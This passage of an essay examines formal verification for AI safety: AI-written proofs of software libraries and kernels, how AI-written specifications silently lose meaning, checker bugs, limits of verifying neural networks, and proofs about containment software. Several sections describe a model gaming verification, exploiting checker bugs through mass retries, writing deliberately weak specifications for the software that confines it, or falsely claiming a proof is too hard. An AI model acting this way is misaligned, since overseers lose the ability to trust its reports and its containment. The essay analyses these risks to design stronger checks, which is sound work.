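Others think that a regulator should never prescribe a method. Hall (2007), an engineer who had used formal methods at Praxis for years, wrote that proof is "no more a guarantee of correctness than testing". That seems too strong for a proved property, but more convincing for a whole system, whose trusted base may contain mistakes. A company that must produce a proof may also spend its effort on whatever is easiest to prove, which is close to Kelly's complaint about Darlington.

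Darlington is also the best evidence against a complete ban on prescribing methods. The standard that came out of it requires mathematical specifications and verification, and engineers were still defending it two decades later. Unlike the Orange Book, it was written by people who knew exactly which software it would cover and had already tried to verify an earlier version of that software.

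## Can proofs written by AI make strict rules affordable?

AI now does much of the labour that made the earlier proofs so expensive. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that an AI model had proved properties of 123 existing software libraries in a few weeks. But someone still has to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement matches what was intended, and AI models are much less reliable at this. All these proofs concern ordinary code, whether written by people or AI. The same methods would also suit the code that confines an AI model.

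### Guessing until the checker accepts

Suppose a model has to prove that the repaired midpoint, low + (high − low) / 2, never exceeds high when low ≤ high. Its first attempt might cite a theorem that doesn't exist, and the proof checker returns an error. Its second attempt cites a real theorem, that half of a non-negative number is no larger than the number itself, but the checker reports that the proof hasn't shown that high − low is non-negative. The model adds that this follows from low ≤ high, and the checker accepts the proof.

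The invented theorem only wasted a little computing time. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Without a checker, the same model's proof would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. For most software, he wrote, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheap AI-written proofs would change that balance. He also expected AI-written code to increase demand for proofs, since he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He expected writing specifications to become the hard part. Models could help translate between English and formal language, and he considered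 losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk".

### What happened in the following year

Models could already do some of this when Kleppmann wrote. *A benchmark for vericoding*, a 2025 study co-written by Max Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications, mostly for small programs. In vericoding, a model is given a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably that Dafny and Verus leave many routine steps to an automatic prover, while Lean usually needs more of the proof written out.

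By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 could turn a one-line specification into a program that computes where two polygons overlap, along with a Lean proof. According to The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026), earlier models had failed at this task.

Larger programs needed much more human help. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. That is 240 lines of proof for every line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4 in 2009 and 48 in a later count. Nobody has to read the proof line by line, so a longer one mainly takes more computing time. But the researchers planned the proof in detail and helped to design its intermediate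 specifications, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it.

Mathematics gives a better idea of how cheap the proofs themselves have become. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude generated about 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to produce it. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, roughly what a company might pay one specialist for a year. In November 2026 Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted the proof, but Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026)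 reports that nobody could explain how it worked.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks Kleppmann's prediction has come true. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. He worries that readers can no longer assume the label means something worthwhile was proved, as they did when a proof took a team years rather than an afternoon.

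### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest test of AI-written proofs on existing software. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the work of writing specifications by reusing tests that programmers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests open-source libraries on random bytes. Each library's developers write a short program, called a fuzz harness, that passes these bytes to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem stating that the harness exits normally on every input under 64 MB.

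In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) compiled each library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that crash it if it touches memory it shouldn't. A proof that this program never crashes therefore also rules out memory errors. A tool generated the theorem from the program's machine code and mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs programs. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker verified it.

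The proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles mentions a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to only 143 million. The typical program has about 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with 183 for xv6, whose researchers proved much more than the absence of crashes.

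The theorem is false if the program has a bug that can crash it. When Claude found such a bug, it repaired the library, the tool generated a new theorem for the repaired version, and Claude tried again. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

A model that is allowed to change the program could cheat by making the library do nothing, so that it never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged every change for an audit. A customer who runs the original library doesn't get the guarantee that Claude proved for the repaired one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic is publishing proofs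 for libraries that needed no changes, along with specifications for those it couldn't prove, and has invited others to check the work.

The proofs also assume that a program runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a fixed 64 MB of memory. An AI company's servers mostly use other processors and run many threads. The memory limit is easier to change because the tool can generate a theorem with a higher one, although Claude would have to repeat the proof. Lim and colleagues also say that the number of tokens used for the proofs still needs to come down.

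### A first result for ordinary servers

Within weeks, the security company Zellic extended this approach to x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof about the complete run of a Linux program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The project began in mid-September, and its first results came out on October 30.

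An x86 program is much harder to analyse than the same program on RISC-V. The C library glibc typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before a program's own code starts as musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used. Glibc also picks different code for different processors. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version Leip's team had to analyse, compared with 14 in musl's version for RISC-V.

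Zellic's proof covers a program from the moment Linux launches it until it exits. But it assumes a specific processor and a version of Linux in which the program's requests for memory never fail. The theorem also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins. Because glibc chooses different code for different processors, a library that runs safely on one could still fail on another. Companies would need to extend the proof or buy identical servers.

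### A true theorem about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Their example is a small library that reads data in pieces. A caller opens the data, requests some number of bytes, requests more if needed, and closes the data. The library is supposed to shorten any request that would run past the end, but it compares the request with the total length instead of the remaining length.

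The harness opens the data, asks once for up to 64 bytes and closes it. Nothing has been read before that request, so the total length equals the remaining length. The code therefore works for every input, and the proof succeeds. But suppose another program has 64 bytes of data and asks for 40 bytes twice. The second request is shorter than the total length, so the library copies 40 bytes when only 24 remain. It reads 16 bytes beyond the end, which could be part of someone's password.

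The paper proposes a different kind of harness that treats its input as a list of calls and makes them in any order that the library's rules permit. A proof would then cover every program that uses the library correctly. But if the rules wrongly allowed a call that reads data after closing it, the caller's mistake could crash the program, and the theorem would be false even for a perfect library. The researchers had AI agents extract the rules from each library's code and documentation, then checked the harnesses by hand. A proof about arbitrarily long lists of calls is much harder to write, so they released harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

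### How a false claim became provable

When a model writes the specification, it can change the meaning without anyone noticing. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics by giving AI models deliberately wrong statements to translate into Lean. One was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 3^x × 3^2 = 5 × 9 = 45.

Kimina, a model trained for such translations, declared x to be a natural number. But no natural number x gives 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true when A is impossible, so Lean would accept a proof that 3^(x+2) equals 51, or any other number. When the researchers gave Kimina the original statement, with 45, it correctly made x a real number (about 1.46).

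The same thing could happen to software that confines an AI model. Suppose its specification assumed both that the list of permitted internet addresses was empty and that the list contained the company's update server. These assumptions contradict each other, so a model could prove that the software blocks every attack, and the checker would accept the proof.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical arguments and had a model introduce an error into each one. They translated both versions and had another model try to prove or disprove the results. If it could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had "silently corrected" the mistake. All four specialised translation models did this often, and the one that translated correct steps best was also the most likely to correct errors this way. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it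 much less often. The test misses some bad translations, because a translation can change a statement's meaning without changing whether it is true.

The retry loop may make this worse. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. A student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects the translated statement, so the system keeps changing it until Lean accepts it, which can correct the student's mistake. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Retrying a proof is safe because the statement to be proved stays fixed, but retrying the statement can change its meaning.

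A translation can also turn a difficult theorem into a trivial one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions have a highest value. If the translation swaps the order of two phrases, the theorem means only that for every point there is a point at least as high. That is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts the wording of both versions, and a prover can prove both.

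### How often the meaning goes wrong

Several studies have compared how often AI-written formal statements pass an automatic check with how often they mean what was intended. The table's third column measures something different in each row, so the figures show the size of each gap but are not a ranking.

| What the models wrote | Passed the automatic check | Had the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
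| Lean versions of 227 university-level mathematical statements | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| TLA+ models of 11 real computer systems | Nearly 100% | Average score of about 46% for matching the real code |
| Verus specifications, for programs that Verus had accepted | All, by selection | About 48% provably equivalent to a reference version |
| OpenAI's machine-checked files for its mathematics papers | All 290 | About 87% stated the theorem that the paper claimed |

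The first row comes from *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which took its statements from four textbooks. About a third of the translations that Lean accepted weren't faithful. Some of these failures came from the source material, because 18 of the statements were false as written or had lost necessary context. The last row is from Novaknown, which gives no reason for the 38 or so mismatches. A mismatched file might, for example, correctly prove a weaker result.

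TLA+ is a language for describing the steps a system can take. SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, published an account of SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests how well models describe real systems in TLA+. The researchers wanted to know whether a model was describing the code or repeating a paper about it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Claude's description of Etcd, a program that keeps records consistent across several computers, passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. It was essentially the published description of the general method that Etcd uses.

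An AI model described a similar program, ZooKeeper, as keeping every vote that a server receives, but the real code replaces an old vote with a new one. A proof based on that description could therefore cover elections that never happen in the real system. Other descriptions left out situations that the real systems always reach, which is more dangerous because a proof would miss any bug in those situations. According to daily.dev's summary, agents such as Claude Code, which can examine a program and retry, did significantly better than models that answered directly.

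Verus checks Rust programs against written specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written specifications that came with programs Verus had accepted. Tests on example inputs and outputs eliminated 23.6% of the specifications. The researchers could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to the intended specification, or about 48% of all those examined. The share that is actually equivalent may be higher, since failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ.

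Another study of Verus, *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), turned specifications into programs to run test cases on them. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the AI-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. AI models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

AI4FM's *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested 30 models and found that the best one got only 8.6% of its TLA+ specifications right. Models have probably improved since then, but even 95% would be too low for a law to rely on a model's specification without further checks, because one wrong specification in twenty could leave a serious vulnerability in the code that confines a model.

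### Errors that never cause a crash

A program can be proven never to crash and still contain logic errors. For example, a bank program might carry out every withdrawal twice, or a sandbox might connect a model to the internet by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. To rule out such errors, someone has to state what the program is supposed to do.

Some of the 239 harnesses already do this in a small way. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. Proving that the harness never crashes then also proves that no data is lost. For other programs, a published standard can serve as the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the official description of the format.

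Most programs have no such standard, but many have documentation. In earlier work, Anthropic had Claude read the documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages, infer properties that the code should have, and test them. Claude found that a function in NumPy, a numerical library, could return a negative number when drawing from a distribution that contains only positive values. Claude's fix was wrong, and the researchers later traced the problem to an unstable calculation. This method can find logic errors, but it can't show that none remain, because the documentation may be incomplete and the model may misread it.

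No documentation describes everything a company wants from the software around an AI model. Engineers could write "the model cannot reach any outside address" in a formal language fairly easily. "The monitor alerts someone whenever the model behaves suspiciously" is much harder to write, because it would need a definition of suspicious behaviour.

### AI can also find holes in the tools

Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. Seven months later, Lean's checker accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Even rare bugs like that one matter more when a model can keep retrying after failed proofs. If each attempt to prove a false statement has a one in ten million chance of exploiting a bug in the checker, a model that makes a million attempts has about a 10% chance of getting an invalid proof accepted. A model that deliberately looks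 for the bug could find it much sooner.

The checker is only part of what must be trusted. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the standard mathematical description of RISC-V that their proof relied on, and another in the tool that translates this description into Lean. Such a mistake could mean that a theorem proved about the described processor doesn't hold for the real one.

A checker can itself be verified. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and Keel is a verified checker for proofs that such programs are safe. This approach is called proof-carrying code. *Keel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to an older, unverified checker. They found several bugs in the older checker, two of them only through this test. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory. Random alterations are a weaker test than a determined AI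 would be, but Keel's correctness proof covers every input.

Independent checkers help too, if they don't share the same mistakes. Anthropic ran the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through a second checker written separately from Lean's own. A regulator could require two or three checkers at little cost.

### Deliberately bad work

Nobody has shown that any of the mistakes so far were deliberate, but a model might do bad work on purpose. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, found high levels of deception. A checker would reject a deliberately bad proof, but if a model wrote a specification that was slightly too weak, the checker would accept a proof of it. A model could also report that a property was too hard to prove. The checker can't determine whether the model really tried, and a company might then drop the requirement.

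The risk is greatest when a model writes the specification for software that will confine it or its successors. Having a different company's model attempt the same proof would help expose a false claim that the proof is difficult. It would help less with a weak specification, because weaker statements are usually easier to prove and the second model would probably succeed too, so somebody has to examine the specification itself.

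### Which checks on the specification would help?

Human review works best when the statement is short and familiar. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, which a mathematician can check without reading the 13 million lines below it. Anthropic also compared its version with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, so nobody had to trust Claude's wording. Few programs have a specification that experts have already agreed on. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, engineers have to decide whether memory can run out, which operations can be interrupted and whether items must leave in the order they arrived.

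Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in stressing how hard the work is. But even experts make mistakes in specifications, as the errors in libcrux showed. Adding AI judges would catch more of these mistakes. If one judge misses a quarter of the bad specifications, two judges whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss only a sixteenth. Models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same ones, though, so the benefit would be smaller.

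Mechanical translation deals with the gap between a program and its mathematical description. A conventional translation program applies fixed rules, so when engineers correct a bad rule, every later translation benefits. An AI model may make a different mistake each time. Proving facts about the machine code goes further by removing most of the need for translation, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to prove.

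A description of the program can still be useful before anyone has connected it to the code. Category Labs, which builds software for a blockchain called Monad, began to verify part of its design from a written document and found a bug within a few weeks, before programmers had started on the code. The company later proved that the finished C++ function matched the description. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software and received 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. An engineer can confirm each reported bug in the real program even if the description is unreliable, but the absence of further reports is only weak evidence that no bugs remain.

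Differential fuzzing is a cheaper way to compare a program with its description. Engineers turn the description into a runnable program, give both programs the same random inputs and compare the results. In the ZooKeeper example, any test in which a server votes twice might reveal that the description kept the old vote. The method needs no expert in formal logic, but it requires a description that can run, and it misses differences that the random inputs never trigger.

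Engineers can also easily test for impossible assumptions, such as 3^x = 5 for a natural number x, by asking a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone or by asking for one concrete case in which they all hold. If nobody can produce such a case, the proof may not apply to any case. For software, the case could be an actual run of the program. These tests would catch Kimina's mistake, but not the theorem about highest values, whose assumptions are possible.

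Engineers can catch a specification that is too weak by damaging the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification, as researchers did with IronFleet's filter for duplicate requests. The developer of a sandbox could remove its internet block, let it skip a log entry or give the model an extra file, and expect the proof to fail each time. This tests only the kinds of damage that someone thinks of, so the choice shouldn't be left to the developer or to the model that wrote the proof. A regulator could choose the damage and keep it secret until the specification is final, much as Canada's nuclear regulator didn't reveal in advance which part of Darlington's software it would inspect.

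## Can anything be proved about the trained model itself?

Because a trained network is a mathematical function, researchers can use software tools to prove narrow facts about it, though mostly for networks far smaller than those behind chatbots. The main obstacles are the size of the networks and the lack of a precise statement worth proving. Engineers can prove much more about the software around a model, and those proofs hold whatever the model's weights are.

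### What a proof about a network says

A proof about a network shows that every input in a chosen set produces an output in a chosen safe set. For a network that reads road signs, the input set might be every slightly brighter or darker version of one photograph of a stop sign, and the safe set would contain only the answer "stop".

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two units that apply ReLU, a rule that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is

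y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose a safety rule requires y to be at most 1. The rule holds because y is the distance between the two inputs, but a tool that tracks only ranges can't prove it. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the tool can only show that y is at most 2. The ranges leave out the fact that the two units can't both be positive. The false alarm about the repaired midpoint line had the same cause.

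Splitting the inputs into two cases proves the rule. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit gives 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first unit gives 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the rule always holds.

Verification is difficult because each unit can be on or off, so every extra unit can double the number of cases to check. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 units can produce about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

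No method is likely to be fast for every network. Researchers can turn any logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT into a network with one hidden layer, so that checking a fact about the network shows whether the puzzle has a solution. A tool that was fast on all such networks would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### What the best tools can handle

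An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures progress in this field. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the networks and the properties that the tools had to prove or refute.

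| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same verdict throughout a region around variants of a sentence |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Acceptable advice across ranges of five inputs |
| Two image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels |
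| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Researchers had designed these problems for such tools, often by shrinking the network. The most relevant networks here are the two transformers, because chatbots are transformers too. Their designers gave them only two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The largest language models with public weights have around a trillion weights, about 13 million times as many as the larger of these two transformers.

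The competition came closest to language with the sentence classifier. A separate, much larger network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A new paraphrase could fall outside the proved region, and the classifier might then classify it differently.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks tend to be less accurate. One such network labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66% of the images, the verification tool α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct after tiny changes to the pixels. Another network, trained to resist changes four times as large, labelled 57% of ordinary images correctly, and for 35% the label was proved to stay correct after those larger changes.

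The verification tools also make mistakes. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Most tools don't yet produce a proof that a small, separate checker could confirm, although the organisers hope to require this eventually. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network runs on rounded numbers. AI is speeding up work on the tools. Two researchers used Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors and came second.

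### Proofs based on understanding a network

A different approach starts with an explanation of how a network does its job. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, can turn such an explanation into a "compact proof". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter calculation.

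*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. If a list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, trying every list would take about 16.8 million runs. But if researchers find that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, they could instead use a proof that, in simplified form, checks that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

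The explanation never fits the weights perfectly, and the proof must allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. If a network has 1,000 leftover errors of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 10, even though random errors would mostly cancel out and add up to about 0.3. The paper identifies the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle.

Since then, researchers have extended the method to models that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and related algebra. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. AI could probably remove that bottleneck, but it wouldn't make the leftover errors smaller. A guarantee of average accuracy is also a weak safety guarantee, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time could still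 do something catastrophic the other 0.1%.

Max Tegmark would prefer to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote Python code for the method the network had learned, and helped to prove the code correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. The approach works here because addition has a short, exact description, but much of what chatbots do has no known description of that kind.

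### Why nobody can prove that a chatbot "does no harm"

Researchers have begun to prove facts about full-sized language models, but only for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's answer to a prompt will pass a fixed test. The tool explores the possible answers as a tree, starting with the most likely words. Suppose it has found answers with a total probability of 65% that pass and 15% that fail. The remaining 20% could pass or fail, so the chance of passing must be between 65% and 85%.

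The researchers tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights. They called a prompt risky if the model had less than a 90% chance of passing, and safe otherwise. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the tool proved that 279 were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and that one was safe. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 risky and 142 safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

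These results are impressive, but the answers were at most 32 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible answers of that length, and an agent may write thousands of times as much. A prompt counted as "safe" could also still produce a bad answer one time in ten.

The test is a bigger problem. For toxicity, it was another neural network, which scores how offensive a text is. A polite and accurate recipe for nerve gas would probably pass. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantees apply only to what the chosen test measures.

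A better test wouldn't fully solve this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged, harm depends on facts about the world. Knowing the dose at which a painkiller damages the liver is useful for a nurse but dangerous for someone who is suicidal. A request for one harmless-looking chemical may be the last step in a plan that a user has spread over twenty conversations. To prove that an answer does no harm, someone would have to state formally who might read it, what they already know and what they might do next. People also disagree about what counts as harm, for example when an honest answer makes someone miserable.

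### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about proofs that concern the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticises Tegmark, Omohundro and the supporters of guaranteed safe AI for expecting too much of such proofs. He mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic model of the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

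Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

Even a perfect model of the world would need a lot of accurate data about the starting conditions. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Small errors in the model or the data also grow over time, so Dickson expects any guarantee to cover only a rough approximation of the world for a short period. Even a valid proof about a machine would be useless if the customer's machine differed from the one in the proof, so somebody would have to keep checking that they match. Chatbot users, for example, can't tell which weights produced the answers they get.

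Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have good models for their own fields. The first point doesn't help much, since knowing the laws of physics doesn't let anyone calculate what a new virus will do to a person. The second is stronger, because a bridge engineer can choose a design simple enough for approximate models and add a safety margin, without simulating every atom.

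His best reply extends this idea to software. Engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also said his first target was infrastructure, meaning the software, cryptography and hardware that a hostile AI might attack, rather than the AI's own behaviour. The two sides are fairly close on this narrower goal. Dickson also wants engineers to verify the code of AI systems, particularly because AI may soon run power plants and water treatment works.

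They still disagree about ambitious cases such as DNA synthesis. One reader objected that the proposal was only to build synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, an easier task than the one Dickson had criticised. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never skips the check. That would stop someone from ordering smallpox, but not a new virus that isn't on the list. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving new DNA harmless would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

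Events since 2024 have partly supported both sides. Omohundro expected AI to become expert at proving theorems by 2026, and it has. Dickson predicted that AI would help much less with models and specifications, which are still the hard part.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some writers argue that verifying an AI's behaviour is impossible in principle. They usually rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

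*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose, for example, that a detector could always tell whether a program will ever print a secret password. For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if A eventually stops, so the detector would reveal whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

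But the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving facts about a particular program. The program "print 7 and stop" never prints the password, and seL4's developers proved far more interesting facts about their kernel. A regulator could require developers to use only programs that come with a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can judge every AI model, but notes that engineers can build provably aligned systems from operations they have already proved. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes an earlier claim based on Rice's theorem, finding that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine is, for example, contained or moral.

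Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for a single language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers. Such a model always stops, and its possible prompts and answers are finite in number, so a computer could in principle check them all against an exact specification, though this would take far too long in practice. An agent that can keep running programs and saving files is closer to the unlimited machines that Turing and Rice studied.

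A system might be safe even if its safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statements unproved. Engineers who design for verification will rarely meet this problem. Omohundro has argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof, but that theorem covers only what follows logically from the chosen axioms.

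A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats each interaction with an AI as a piece of data x, containing the input, the output and the safety policy. It shows that a fixed, sound proof system can't prove the combined statement "x obeys the policy and has complexity above n" when n is large enough.

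The proof works by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could search through all its proofs and print the first x it found. That program would need only a fixed number of digits plus enough to write down n, so it would be a short description of x, contradicting the proof that x has no short description.

This doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every safe interaction of high complexity. The combined statement is unprovable because of its second half, the claim of high complexity. Gregory Chaitin established that limit in 1974, and it has nothing to do with safety. Suppose the policy is that an answer must end in 0. A string of a billion random digits followed by a 0 has enormous complexity, but anyone can prove that it obeys the policy by looking at the last digit. Hasan's own advice is to attach a proof to each output,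 which would be pointless if the policy half were unprovable. The theorem therefore adds almost nothing to the case against verifying AI.

### What engineers can prove around the model

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It does suggest proving that AI-written code, containment measures and the software that connects a model to its tools meet precise specifications. The assessment is more credible because some of the strongest advocates of proof contributed to it, including Dalrymple and Tegmark, who helped to coordinate the writing.

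A proof about containment has a great advantage over a proof about weights because the company can retrain the model every week without redoing it. The proof can assume that the model is an unknown program that might do anything. The HACMS researchers took this approach when they let attackers control one compartment of a helicopter's computer.

Amazon already sells computing that uses this approach. Its Nitro Isolation Engine separates virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) says that engineers designed the engine from the start to be verified, as Omohundro recommends. Amazon has proved that one customer's virtual machine can't read or alter another's private data, apart from information a virtual machine is allowed to release. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that the models and proofs total about 330,000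 lines.

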